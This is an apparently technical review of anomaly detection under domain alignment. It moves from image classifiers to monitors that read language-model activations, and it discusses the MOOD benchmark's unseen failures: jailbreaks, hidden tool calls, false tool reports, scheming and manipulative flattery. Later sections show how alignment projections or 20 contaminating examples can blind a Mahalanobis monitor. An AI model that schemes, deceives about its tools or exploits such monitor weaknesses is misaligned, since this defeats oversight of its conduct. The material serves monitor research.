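Yang and colleagues divide an input x into class features x_y, which determine its label y, and domain features x_d, which determine its domain. They write z for the features the network computes. The mutual information I(a; b) measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and it is zero when the two are independent. In their idealised account, training minimises

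I(x; z) − β I(z; y),

a trade-off known as the information bottleneck. The first term penalises whatever the features retain about the input, the second rewards what they retain about the label, and β sets the balance. The theorem states that if z minimises this loss and keeps all the information about the label, then I(x_d; z) = 0.

The proof compares representations that keep all the label information. They all have the same I(z; y), so only the first term can differ. This term equals the entropy of z, because the network computes z from x without randomness. The entropy is lowest when z carries only the label. Since the label is independent of the domain features, z is then independent of them too.

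The loss of domain information that Yang and colleagues call inevitable follows only under their assumptions. The domain features must be independent of the class features, which fails if a disease changes how tissue takes up stain. The class features alone must determine the label throughout the training data. Training must also compress the features fully, although the usual cross-entropy loss has no term that penalises I(x; z), the mutual information between the input and its features. Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice.

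Even with these assumptions, the theorem doesn't establish that a monitor will miss foreign images. Its mutual information is an average over the training data, which all come from one domain. An encoder could output the correct label for every tissue slide and a special code for anything else. On the training data, it would behave exactly like an encoder that outputs only labels, so it would have the same loss and also satisfy I(x_d; z) = 0. But the special code would identify every foreign image. The theorem shows that training doesn't reward sensitivity to the domain. It doesn't cover how a real network generalises, which determines how the network responds to a foreign image.

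For partial compression, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which caps how accurately anyone can guess a quantity from limited information about it. Suppose half of the images are foreign. If the features carry 0.1 bits of information about which images these are, every detector that uses the features must get at least 32% of the images wrong. An error rate of 5% requires at least 0.71 bits. Having that much information doesn't guarantee a low error rate, because a detector may not use all the information that the features contain.

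### Domain Bench

To test the idea, Yang and colleagues built Domain Bench from 11 narrow data sets: butterflies, playing cards, colon tissue, satellite images, clothing, food, waste, plant leaves, rocks, kidney tissue and yoga poses. For each data set, they withheld a random third of the classes from training and used them as in-domain novelties, repeating this for five random selections. The out-of-domain test images were handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes, everyday objects and chest X-rays.

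They fine-tuned two networks on each data set, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and DINOv2, which was pretrained without labels on a large and varied image collection. They also trained a ResNet-50 with a contrastive loss. For reference, they computed nearest-neighbour distances on DINOv2 features without fine-tuning.

The table gives mean FPR@95 in per cent, excluding the rock data, which Yang and colleagues treat as an outlier. Domain Bench follows the OpenOOD convention, so FPR@95 is a false-alarm rate on normal images. Random guessing would score 95%.

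| Features | Score | In-domain novelties | Out-of-domain images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2 | nearest neighbours | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | nearest neighbours | 61.9 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuned ResNet | classifier confidence | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| Fine-tuned ResNet | nearest neighbours | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| Fine-tuned ResNet | Mahalanobis distance | 59.9 | 16.2 |

The first two rows are the most directly comparable because they use the same pretrained network and the same kind of score. Fine-tuning lowered the false-alarm rate by 18 points for in-domain novelties but raised it by about 25 points for out-of-domain images.

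The likely reason is that the two tasks depend on different distances. General-purpose features place satellite images far from digits but place aerial views of forests and rivers fairly close together. Training to classify pushes the known classes apart, which helps separate a new class from them, but it can also shrink differences that don't help classification. Yang and colleagues conclude that a single representation trained on one domain can't be best at both tasks. That limit applies to a single trained encoder, since combining its features with the frozen general-purpose features would keep both kinds of information.

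However, the results suggest that the trained networks had kept more domain information than the word "collapse" implies. On kidney tissue, the fine-tuned ResNet's confidence gave an FPR@95 of 76.6% on out-of-domain images, while the Mahalanobis distance computed from the same network gave 3.8%, so most of the failure there came from the confidence score. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments set only a lower bound on the domain information in the features and do not show that it is zero.

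Two details of the set-up also affect the comparison. The ResNet received images 64 pixels wide, while DINOv2 was fine-tuned on images of 224, so differences between the two networks aren't only due to training. Yang and colleagues also chose detector settings with validation images from Tiny ImageNet, another part of which serves as an out-of-domain test set. (Their abstract gives 53% as the figure for handwritten digits. In the results, 53.0% is the average over all out-of-domain images for the colon classifier, and the figure for digits is 38.2%.)

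### A filter on frozen features

Their remedy gives each task its own features:

1. Compute the nearest-neighbour distance of every training image in the frozen DINOv2 features, with 50 neighbours by default.
2. Set a threshold that 99% of the training images fall below.
3. Reject any new image above the threshold as out-of-domain.
4. Score the remaining images with a second detector, which uses the trained features.

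Yang and colleagues prefer this to averaging the two detectors' scores, because the weaker detector on each task would degrade the stronger one's results. The table shows FPR@95 for the fine-tuned ResNet without and with the filter, using nearest neighbours as the second detector.

| Data set | In-domain novelties | Out-of-domain images |
|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 40.0 → 41.5 | 13.2 → 0.2 |
| Satellite images | 48.4 → 49.6 | 31.3 → 1.5 |
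| Food | 73.3 → 73.5 | 62.7 → 2.3 |
| Waste | 77.9 → 76.5 | 33.3 → 2.1 |
| Kidney tissue | 92.6 → 92.2 | 31.6 → 0.4 |
| Yoga poses | 83.3 → 84.0 | 33.7 → 11.4 |
| Rocks | 77.3 → 75.1 | 61.8 → 52.5 |

The filter improved detection of out-of-domain images on every data set and in all five random selections of classes. It helped little with in-domain novelties, and the kidney detector remained close to chance on them.

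On the rock data, the filter failed because its threshold was too high. The frozen features separated out-of-domain images well, with an FPR@95 of 6.6%, but some training images were unusual, including a kitchen countertop labelled as marble. These outliers raised the threshold to a distance of about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue, which let many out-of-domain images through. Setting the threshold at the 98th percentile instead of the 99th reduced FPR@95 from 52.5% to 27.9%, but a lower percentile also makes the filter reject more normal images before they reach the second detector.

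The printed algorithm doesn't fully explain the results. On colon tissue, the frozen features separate out-of-domain images almost perfectly, so a strict filter should give an FPR@95 of about 1% whichever detector comes second. The published figures are 0.2% with nearest neighbours, 0.7% with ReAct (which clips unusually large activations) and 6.9% with the Mahalanobis distance. The tested version may have combined the two scores or used a different threshold.

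Yang and colleagues also argue that collapse affects nearby domains, which are more likely to turn up by mistake. In their example, a colon-tissue classifier receives chest X-rays, and the filter reduces ReAct's FPR@95 from 41.0% to 0.4%. But using the classifier's confidence as the detector already gave 3.3% without a filter, so the large improvement is mostly due to ReAct being a poor choice of detector here.

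### What this implies for an alignment loss

Yang and colleagues did not test MMD or any other alignment loss, so any conclusion about alignment is an inference. Alignment also aims for features that don't reveal the domain, but an MMD loss compares only the domains in the training data. If those are two hospitals, the loss penalises features that distinguish one hospital's slides from the other's, and it does not necessarily remove features that distinguish a slide from a handwritten digit.

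For example, suppose a feature equals 1 for tissue from either hospital and 0 for a digit. Dropping this feature doesn't change the MMD between the hospitals, so it doesn't change the alignment loss, and it may not change the classification loss either. A network could still lose the feature because training doesn't require it, as Yang and colleagues describe, but alignment would not be the cause.

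The danger is greater for features that differ between the hospitals and also help identify foreign images. Suppose the shade of the stain is 0.9 at one hospital, 1.1 at the other and 0 for a digit. An encoder that ignores shade brings the MMD to zero but loses one sign that the digit is foreign. An encoder that maps every shade between 0.9 and 1.1 to 1 and leaves lower values unchanged also brings the MMD to zero, but it keeps the digit at 0. The loss is the same for both encoders, which is the earlier problem that features can be invariant without being informative.

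Alignment could remove more of these signs as the training domains become more varied. Aligning images from two hospitals may remove only some information about colour, while aligning photographs, cartoons and sketches could also remove texture and shading. If the unlabelled target data include the foreign images, the loss pulls them directly towards the source, and the a/e limit on detection applies when alignment is exact.

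A direct experiment would train the same encoder on several hospitals with λ at zero and at a range of positive values, using several seeds. It would need four test groups:

- normal tissue from an unseen hospital
- withheld tissue classes from the training hospitals
- withheld tissue classes from the unseen hospital
- foreign images, such as digits and X-rays

If alignment removes the features that distinguish foreign images from tissue, the monitor should detect foreign images less well as λ rises, even if it raises fewer false alarms at the unseen hospital. Researchers could also freeze each encoder and train a simple classifier on its features to separate tissue from foreign images. If that classifier still worked when the monitor failed, the features would still contain the information, and the failure would come from the monitor's score. Researchers could measure how much is lost without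 alignment by training an encoder on images from a single hospital.

### When a shifted input counts as normal

Domain Bench's normal test images come from the same data sets as its training images, so none of them are valid images with an unfamiliar look. The benchmark therefore can't show the main benefit of alignment. Whether alignment appears to help depends on whether a test includes valid images that look unfamiliar and how it labels them.

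Suppose a monitor's scores for each kind of image are bell-shaped with standard deviation 1. Before alignment, the mean score is 0 for ordinary images, 2 for shifted but valid images, and 3 for images of unknown classes. After alignment, the means are 0, 0 and 2.5. With equal numbers of each kind, the AUROC is as follows.

| Test | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted images left out | 0.98 | 0.96 |
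| Shifted images count as normal | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Shifted images count as anomalies | 0.95 | 0.73 |

The same change to the monitor is a small loss, a clear gain or a large loss, depending on the test.

Researchers have used different rules to decide whether a covariate-shifted image is an anomaly. According to *ImageNet-OOD*, a 2020 method called Generalized ODIN counted all such images as anomalies, while later work counted them all as normal on the grounds that a model should handle them. Another rule, failure detection, counts a shifted image as normal only if the classifier labels it correctly. Under this rule, alignment can change which images are anomalies, because an image that the classifier begins to label correctly becomes normal. This makes AUROC hard to compare between aligned and unaligned models.

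Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Semantic OOD Detection in Unseen Domains*, study the case most favourable to invariance. Their detector trains on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons. It must then flag new classes in an unseen domain, such as sketches, while treating a sketch of a known animal as normal. A generator produces a version of a training image with the same content in a random style, and one loss term penalises the distance between the two images' features. Like the method of Cao and colleagues, this term compares pairs of images instead of groups. A second term trains the network to score training images differently from artificial anomalies made by mixing classes.

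The next table gives AUROC (%) on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, before and after adding only the invariance term. DDU measures the density of features, and the one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around normal features.

| Detector | Plain training | With invariance term |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | 78.0 | 78.8 |
| Energy score | 80.1 | 80.9 |
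| DDU | 55.6 | 73.0 |
| One-class support vector machine | 49.5 | 65.6 |

The average over the four detectors rose from 65.8% to 74.6%, but nearly all of the gain came from the two detectors that use features directly. The best detector improved by only 0.8 points, well within the standard error of about 3. On VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, the average rose by 9 points, mostly because of the support vector machine, which had started below chance. On coloured digits, where plain training left every detector near chance, all four gained between 8 and 22 points. Invariance therefore seems most useful for detectors that measure distances or densities in feature space, or when a misleading cue such as colour dominates training. Wang and colleagues did not test the artificial anomalies without the invariance term, so it is less clear how much invariance contributes to their full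 method.

There is less evidence on MMD itself in this setting. *Simple Domain Generalization Methods are Strong Baselines for Open Domain Generalization* (2023) tested MMD and covariance matching on unseen domains that also contained unknown classes. Both did worse than plain training in part of the comparison but did better on classes that appeared in fewer of the training domains.

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues the opposite, that detectors should flag covariate shift, and tests whether existing detectors do. By this standard, an alignment loss that makes shifted images look normal harms the detector, unless it also makes the network's predictions on those images reliable.

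Older benchmarks can unintentionally penalise alignment. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that a score based only on low-level image statistics, designed to detect covariate shift, almost perfectly solved a classic benchmark with handwritten digits as the normal class. An encoder that removed style could score worse on such a benchmark even if it kept all its information about classes. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a test in which every normal image has a covariate shift and the anomalies differ only in meaning, so a detector that reacts to style would do badly.

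*OpenOOD v1.5* tested the same detectors with and without shifted images counted as normal. On ImageNet-1K, including them lowered most detectors' AUROC on the harder anomalies by more than 10 points. It also changed the detectors' ranking. Classifier confidence scored higher than SHE, which compares features with stored class patterns, on the standard test (76.0% against 73.8%), but slightly lower when the test included shifted images (60.8% against 61.2%). Training on heavily altered images with AugMix improved classifier confidence on both tests, by 1.5 and 2.4 points, so making a network less sensitive to style need not weaken its detection of new classes. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses this kind of test.

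*Face4FairShifts* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 100,000 faces in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Its "sensory" task treats a face in a new style as an anomaly, while its semantic task across domains treats it as normal and requires the detector to flag only new classes. Running an aligned and an unaligned detector on both tasks would show how much detection of new styles a developer gives up for better detection of new classes.

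The two-stage filter requires the same decision. Yang and colleagues assume that no normal image is out-of-domain, so their filter may reject valid slides from a new hospital before an aligned detector can score them. To accept those slides, a developer would have to include normal images from several hospitals when setting the threshold and check that the filter still rejects foreign images.

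## Monitors that read a language model's internal activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a vector for each token at every layer. These vectors, called activations, can serve as the features of an anomaly monitor, just as an image encoder's output can. The developer runs acceptable conversations through the model, records the activations at a chosen layer and token, and fits a distribution to them. The monitor flags a new conversation if its activations lie far from that distribution. It needs no examples of bad behaviour, so it might catch failures that nobody anticipated. It may also flag harmless conversations of an unfamiliar kind, and an alignment loss such as maximum mean discrepancy might reduce those false alarms.

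### A benchmark of unseen failures

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, built a benchmark called MOOD to measure how well monitors catch new kinds of failure. Developers have trained existing safety classifiers on so many known failures that it is hard to find one that is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitors on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and tested them on seven kinds of failure that the set leaves out:

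- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training
- false claims about tools that are missing or have failed
- tool calls that the assistant hides from the user
- insecure code
- scheming, in which the assistant's reasoning mentions that it may be under test and plans for later harm
- extreme flattery of the user
- attempts to control the user

The method combines three scores. The first comes from a guard model, a language model fine-tuned on the labelled conversations. The second is the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's final-layer activations at the last token from a Gaussian fitted to the same activations on safe training conversations. The third is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts a new conversation. Perplexity uses the model's output probabilities, so it isn't an activation monitor.

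The combined score is the guard model's score plus λ times the anomaly score. λ is the largest value that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so the unseen failures did not influence the choice. The alarm threshold flags 1% of familiar safe test conversations, or about 22 out of 2,160.

The table gives the percentage of conversations flagged by monitors based on the language model Gemma 2 9B. Higher percentages are better in every row except the last, which covers harmless conversations translated into Swahili.

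| Test set | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Flattery | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
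| Controlling replies | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Mean of the seven new failures | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |
| Mean of all eight unsafe sets | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Harmless Swahili | 0.0 | 10.9 | 98.4 | 97.8 |

The anomaly scores helped most with jailbreaks and scheming. They barely helped with tools and code, where every combination in the table missed more than 90% of failures. Feng and colleagues attribute perplexity's weak results there to averaging over tokens. If 10 tokens in a 500-token conversation have a prediction loss of 8 and the rest have a loss of 2, the average rises only from 2 to 2.12.

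The benefit also depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. With a threshold that flags 0.5% of familiar safe conversations, adding the Mahalanobis distance raised mean recall on the eight unsafe sets by only 1.2 points, from 33.7% to 34.9%. At 2%, it raised recall by 12.2 points, from 44.1% to 56.3%. (The same comparison gives 43.1% for the Mahalanobis combination at 1%, against 44.8% in the main results, so differences of a point or two are uncertain.)

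Training the guard model on more kinds of failure did not reliably solve the problem. Feng and colleagues added six of the seven failures to its training data and tested it on the seventh. To separate the benefit of variety from the effect of similarity between test sets, they compared this model with the combined detections of guard models each trained on one extra failure. Variety clearly helped with hidden tool calls and scheming, but made little difference for most of the others.

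### Activations along one axis

To see what the Mahalanobis distance is sensitive to, Feng and colleagues plotted the directions in which the activations of a 32-billion-parameter guard model vary most. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one axis, from safe to unsafe. Flattery and controlling replies also lay near this axis, while tool deception and insecure code lay further away. The Mahalanobis distance gave the largest relative gains for failures far from the axis.

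Relative gains are misleading here because some starting values were close to zero. Recall for insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative gain, while recall for jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%. The plot may help explain which failures look unusual, but distance from the axis was not enough to trigger the alarm.

Feng and colleagues suggest that training can make a model represent conversations similarly when their differences don't matter for the training task, much as Yang and colleagues argue for image classifiers. Yet the fine-tuned guard model's activations worked better than the pretrained model's, with mean recall on the eight unsafe sets of 44.8% against 39.4% when using last-token activations. This is consistent with the image results, where fine-tuning harmed the detection of images from unfamiliar domains but helped with new classes from a familiar one. Most MOOD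 failures probably resemble the second case, since they involve new behaviour in fairly ordinary text.

MOOD lacks matching harmless examples for most of its failures, such as secure code to compare with its insecure code, or honest reports to compare with its false reports about failed tools. If the distance flags a conversation about code, the benchmark can't show whether the security flaw or the presence of code caused the flag. An aligned monitor that stopped reacting to code could therefore score worse on MOOD even if it recognised insecure code just as well as before.

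### Twenty Swahili conversations

The Swahili result shows how badly a distance monitor can handle covariate shift. But Feng and colleagues reduced the false-alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6% by adding only 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Gaussian. Mean recall on the eight unsafe sets stayed at 44.8%.

A short calculation shows how so few examples can have such a large effect. Suppose Swahili conversations all lie at a Mahalanobis distance D from the mean, in about the same direction, and make up a share ε of the fitting data. Including them stretches the Gaussian in that direction, so their squared distance falls from D² to about

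D² / (1 + εD²),

which is always below 1/ε. With 20 such conversations among 40,000, a distance of 200 falls to about 44. If ordinary variation contributes a distance of 60 in other directions, the total is about 74, well within the range of 50 to 100 that Feng and colleagues give as typical.

The calculation is the same if the 20 conversations are jailbreaks that someone mistook for safe ones. At that contamination rate of 0.05%, they could add at most 0.0000005 to MMD² once the normal features match. The data for fitting the Gaussian may therefore need more careful checking than the data for an alignment loss.

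MOOD includes no failures translated into Swahili, so the guard model's false-alarm rate of zero could mean either that it handles Swahili well or that it never flags anything in Swahili. Adding the 20 samples preserved recall on the original failures, but the results don't show what happened to recall in the new language.

### Removing a domain from text representations

Feng and colleagues did not train with an alignment loss, so their work does not show whether MMD would do better than adding a few samples. The evidence on MMD here is indirect, because it comes from studies that changed a language model's representations for other purposes and did not measure detection of unseen failures.

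Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, use MMD to remove a chosen concept, such as gender, from fixed text representations. Their method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection, which keeps r directions of the feature space and discards the rest. With U as a matrix of r columns, the projection is P = UUᵀ, and training minimises

γ‖UᵀU − I‖² + Σ MMD²(group i, group j),

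where the sum runs over pairs of groups, such as biographies of men and of women. The first term keeps the columns close to perpendicular and of unit length. After training, an eigendecomposition turns the result into an exact projection. The kernel is Gaussian, with its bandwidth set from the mean distance between pairs of samples instead of the median.

If the groups are prompt domains instead of genders, this becomes a domain-alignment method for a frozen language model. Unlike a freely trained encoder, a projection also can't lower the loss by rescaling all the features.

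A projection can still hide anomalies. Saillenfest and Lemberger's claim that it preserves distances between representations holds only for differences within the directions it keeps. Suppose activations have two coordinates, with ordinary chat centred at (0, 0) with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, and harmless code centred at (6, 0). Aligning the two removes the first coordinate.

| Conversation | Position | Distance before | Distance after |
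|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless code | (6, 0) | 6.0 | 0 |
| Insecure code | (6, 1) | 6.1 | 1 |
| Deceptive chat | (4, 1) | 4.1 | 1 |

The threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chat is 3.0 before alignment and 2.6 afterwards, so the monitor flags all three conversations before alignment and none afterwards. Little is lost on code, because the monitor could hardly tell insecure code from harmless code even before alignment. But the monitor does lose a useful warning about the deceptive reply, because that reply differed from ordinary chat mainly in the direction that separates chat from code.

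Removing a concept can also remove information correlated with it. LEOPARD's test data include 399,423 biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 occupations. If most nurses in the data are women and most surgeons are men, the projection must lose some information about occupation to match the two genders' distributions. Another test set balances tweets by both dialect and sentiment, so this conflict need not arise there. The equivalent for prompts would be balancing topics across domains before computing MMD.

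Saillenfest and Lemberger note that MMD doesn't explicitly force the groups' means to match, so a linear classifier may still recover the concept. In a second version, they first apply LEACE, an existing method that removes linear information about a concept, then use MMD on what remains.

A small difference in means affects a Mahalanobis monitor even more. Suppose 100 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1, and another has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the new domain shifts that last coordinate by 0.1, the shift is 10 standard deviations, enough to flag nearly every harmless conversation at a 1% threshold. With σ² = 200, MMD² is only about 0.00003, so the alignment loss would be almost zero. Rescaling the activations with the monitor's covariance matrix before computing MMD would make the two measures much more consistent about which differences are large.

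### MMD at selected layers of a driving model

Changing a large model's activations directly takes more compute than projecting them afterwards, but small adapters make it practical. *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts vision-language models (language models that also take images) to drive in a new city. The models have between 1.6 and 3 billion parameters and predict a car's path over the next three seconds from camera images and a text instruction. The source and target cities are Boston and Singapore in one benchmark, and Pittsburgh and Miami in the other.

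Cui and colleagues first looked for the layers where changing the city affects the predicted path. They took 100 pairs of similar driving scenes from the two cities, replaced the image or text activations at one layer of the target run with those from the source run, and measured how far the predicted path moved. A simple classifier was much less useful because it could identify the city with over 95% accuracy at every layer, and a layer can contain information about the domain that has little effect on the output.

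An MMD loss acts on the layers where images mattered most, which were the first two layers in one model, the first four in another, and 25 of the 26 in the third. The loss compares average image activations from the two cities and trains low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the model's frozen weights. A separate loss on labelled source data trains adapters in the layers where text mattered most.

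In an ablation on the Boston-to-Singapore task, removing MMD widened the difference in error between the two cities by 0.24, 0.19 and 0.34 metres for the three models. This supports using MMD at selected layers, but the difference between cities is a poor measure of success because it can grow even when a model improves in both. In the main comparison, the full method reduced one model's average error from 4.51 to 4.25 metres in Singapore and from about 1.96 to 1.10 metres in Boston, so the difference grew from 2.55 to 3.15 metres. In the ablation, the difference is 2.37 metres for what should be the same method and model, a discrepancy larger than the effect of MMD.

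By contrast, training with MMD alone raised the same model's error to 9.66 metres in Singapore and about 8.0 metres in Boston. The difference between the cities shrank because the model had become bad in both. Training with MMD alone narrowed the gap and raised the target error in all six combinations of model and benchmark. Adding MMD at every layer to ordinary adapter training also raised the target error slightly in all six, by 0.01 to 0.03 metres.

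The MMD settings are hard to reproduce. The paper lists fixed bandwidths of 0.1, 1 and 10 in one place and multiples of each batch's median distance in another. It gives a batch size of 1 for fine-tuning but no separate figure for the MMD step. If that step also compared only one scene from each city, the median would equal the distance between the two scenes, and the loss would be the same however far apart they were.

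Cui and colleagues didn't test an anomaly monitor, so their study doesn't show whether unusual scenes can still be detected from the adapted activations. They ran one of the adapted models on 100 difficult scenarios, including snow, night driving and construction zones, and all methods made large errors. A first test of a monitor could check whether activations from those scenarios lie further from those of ordinary driving before or after alignment.

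Adapters in the first few layers affect the activations in every later layer, even if the later weights stay frozen, so a developer who uses them would have to refit the monitor's Gaussian and reset its threshold. Adapters in the deployed model would also change its answers, whereas a projection applied only to the monitor's input would not.

### Moving probes between models

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) uses paired data instead of MMD to connect two representations. A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept, such as toxicity, in a model's activations. Lee and Kondor trained 11 linear probes on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, then moved them to other models without using labels from those models.

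They passed the same unlabelled texts through both models and fitted a regression between the two sets of activations. They limited the regression to the directions that the probes use, which they found by singular value decomposition of the probes' weights. Each text pairs one activation in the first model with one in the second, so the regression can't match the overall distributions while swapping safe and unsafe texts, which an MMD loss can do.

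The table gives the AUROC of five probes in their original model and after transfer. The last column is a control with a randomly initialised target model.

| Concept | Original | Smaller Qwen model | Mistral | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
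| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

Good transfer for one concept evidently doesn't guarantee good transfer for another. On Mistral, a model from a different developer, the sentiment probe lost almost nothing, while the jailbreak probe lost 30 points. Even a high jailbreak score may reflect only word choice, because a classifier using only word and phrase counts reached 0.981 on the same test. Every jailbreak in that test contained at least one of 50 telltale words.

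Lee and Kondor report that transfer improves with more unlabelled text, but the variety of the text should matter too. They use ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero, most strongly in directions where the activations vary little. For a direction in which the activations have variance s² across n texts, it keeps a fraction ns²/(ns² + α) of the coefficient, where α is the penalty. With 2,000 texts and α = 100, it keeps 95% for a variance of 1 but only 0.2% for a variance of 0.0001. If the texts are all film reviews, the activations will vary a lot in directions related to sentiment but may hardly vary in directions related to jailbreaks.

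Similarly, an MMD loss that aligns ordinary English chat with ordinary Swahili chat does not directly control what happens to tool calls or jailbreaks in either language. More conversations of the same kind would make the MMD estimate less noisy but would not fix this.

Lee and Kondor also tested concepts for which the set had no probe. On the smaller Qwen model, mapping only the directions used by the existing probes gave an AUROC of 0.681 for detecting privacy violations, compared with 0.952 for mapping the full activations. They see the lower score as useful because a developer can tell from it that the probes don't cover the concept. For a monitor of unforeseen failures, though, it is a drawback, because a representation that keeps only what known probes need may have discarded the information that would reveal a new failure.

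### An experiment with held-out domains and failures

A direct test would combine MOOD's unseen failures with alignment across prompt domains. It could run as follows.

1. Collect harmless conversations from several domains, such as English chat, coding, tool use and other languages. Use some domains for development and keep at least two for the final test. People should check the conversations, so that alignment uses only normal data, and should balance topics across domains where possible.
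2. Write failures in every domain, each with a harmless counterpart. A false claim that a tool worked would go with an honest report that it failed, and insecure code with a secure version. Keep several kinds of failure out of development altogether.
3. Freeze the language model and train a projection of its activations with MMD. Rescale the activations first, using a covariance matrix from the development data.
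4. Choose the layer, projection size, bandwidths and loss weight by leave-one-domain-out validation on the development domains, then freeze them all.
5. Train the final projection on harmless conversations from the development domains and the new domains. Fit the monitor's Gaussian to separate harmless conversations from the development domains, and set its threshold to flag 1% of others.
6. Test once on the final domains and the held-out failures, and repeat the training with several random seeds.

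The main baseline is the same monitor without alignment. A second baseline should leave the activations unaligned and add 20 harmless conversations from each new domain to the data used to fit the Gaussian, since this worked so well for Swahili. To make the comparison fair, another version of this baseline should add as many harmless conversations from the new domains as the MMD loss uses. A third baseline should use a random projection of the same size, to show how much of any change comes from having fewer dimensions.

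The results should include the false-alarm rate in each new domain and the recall for each kind of failure, both at the threshold set in step 5. They should also include the AUROC for separating failures from their harmless counterparts. If alignment reduces recall on insecure code but leaves this AUROC unchanged, the monitor has probably just stopped reacting to code. If the AUROC also falls, alignment has removed or weakened information the monitor used to detect the failure itself.

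The test sets must be large enough to show small changes in the false alarm rate. With 500 harmless conversations, a measured false alarm rate of 1% has a standard error of about 0.44 points, and 5,000 conversations reduce it to 0.14. A recall of 45% on 1,000 failures has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Testing two monitors on the same failures usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference in their recall than testing them on separate failures.

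Two further runs would test the assumptions about the data. One would draw the same number of alignment conversations from a single topic, to measure the effect of coverage. The other would replace 1%, 5% or 20% of the new domains' alignment data with failures, to measure the effect of contamination.
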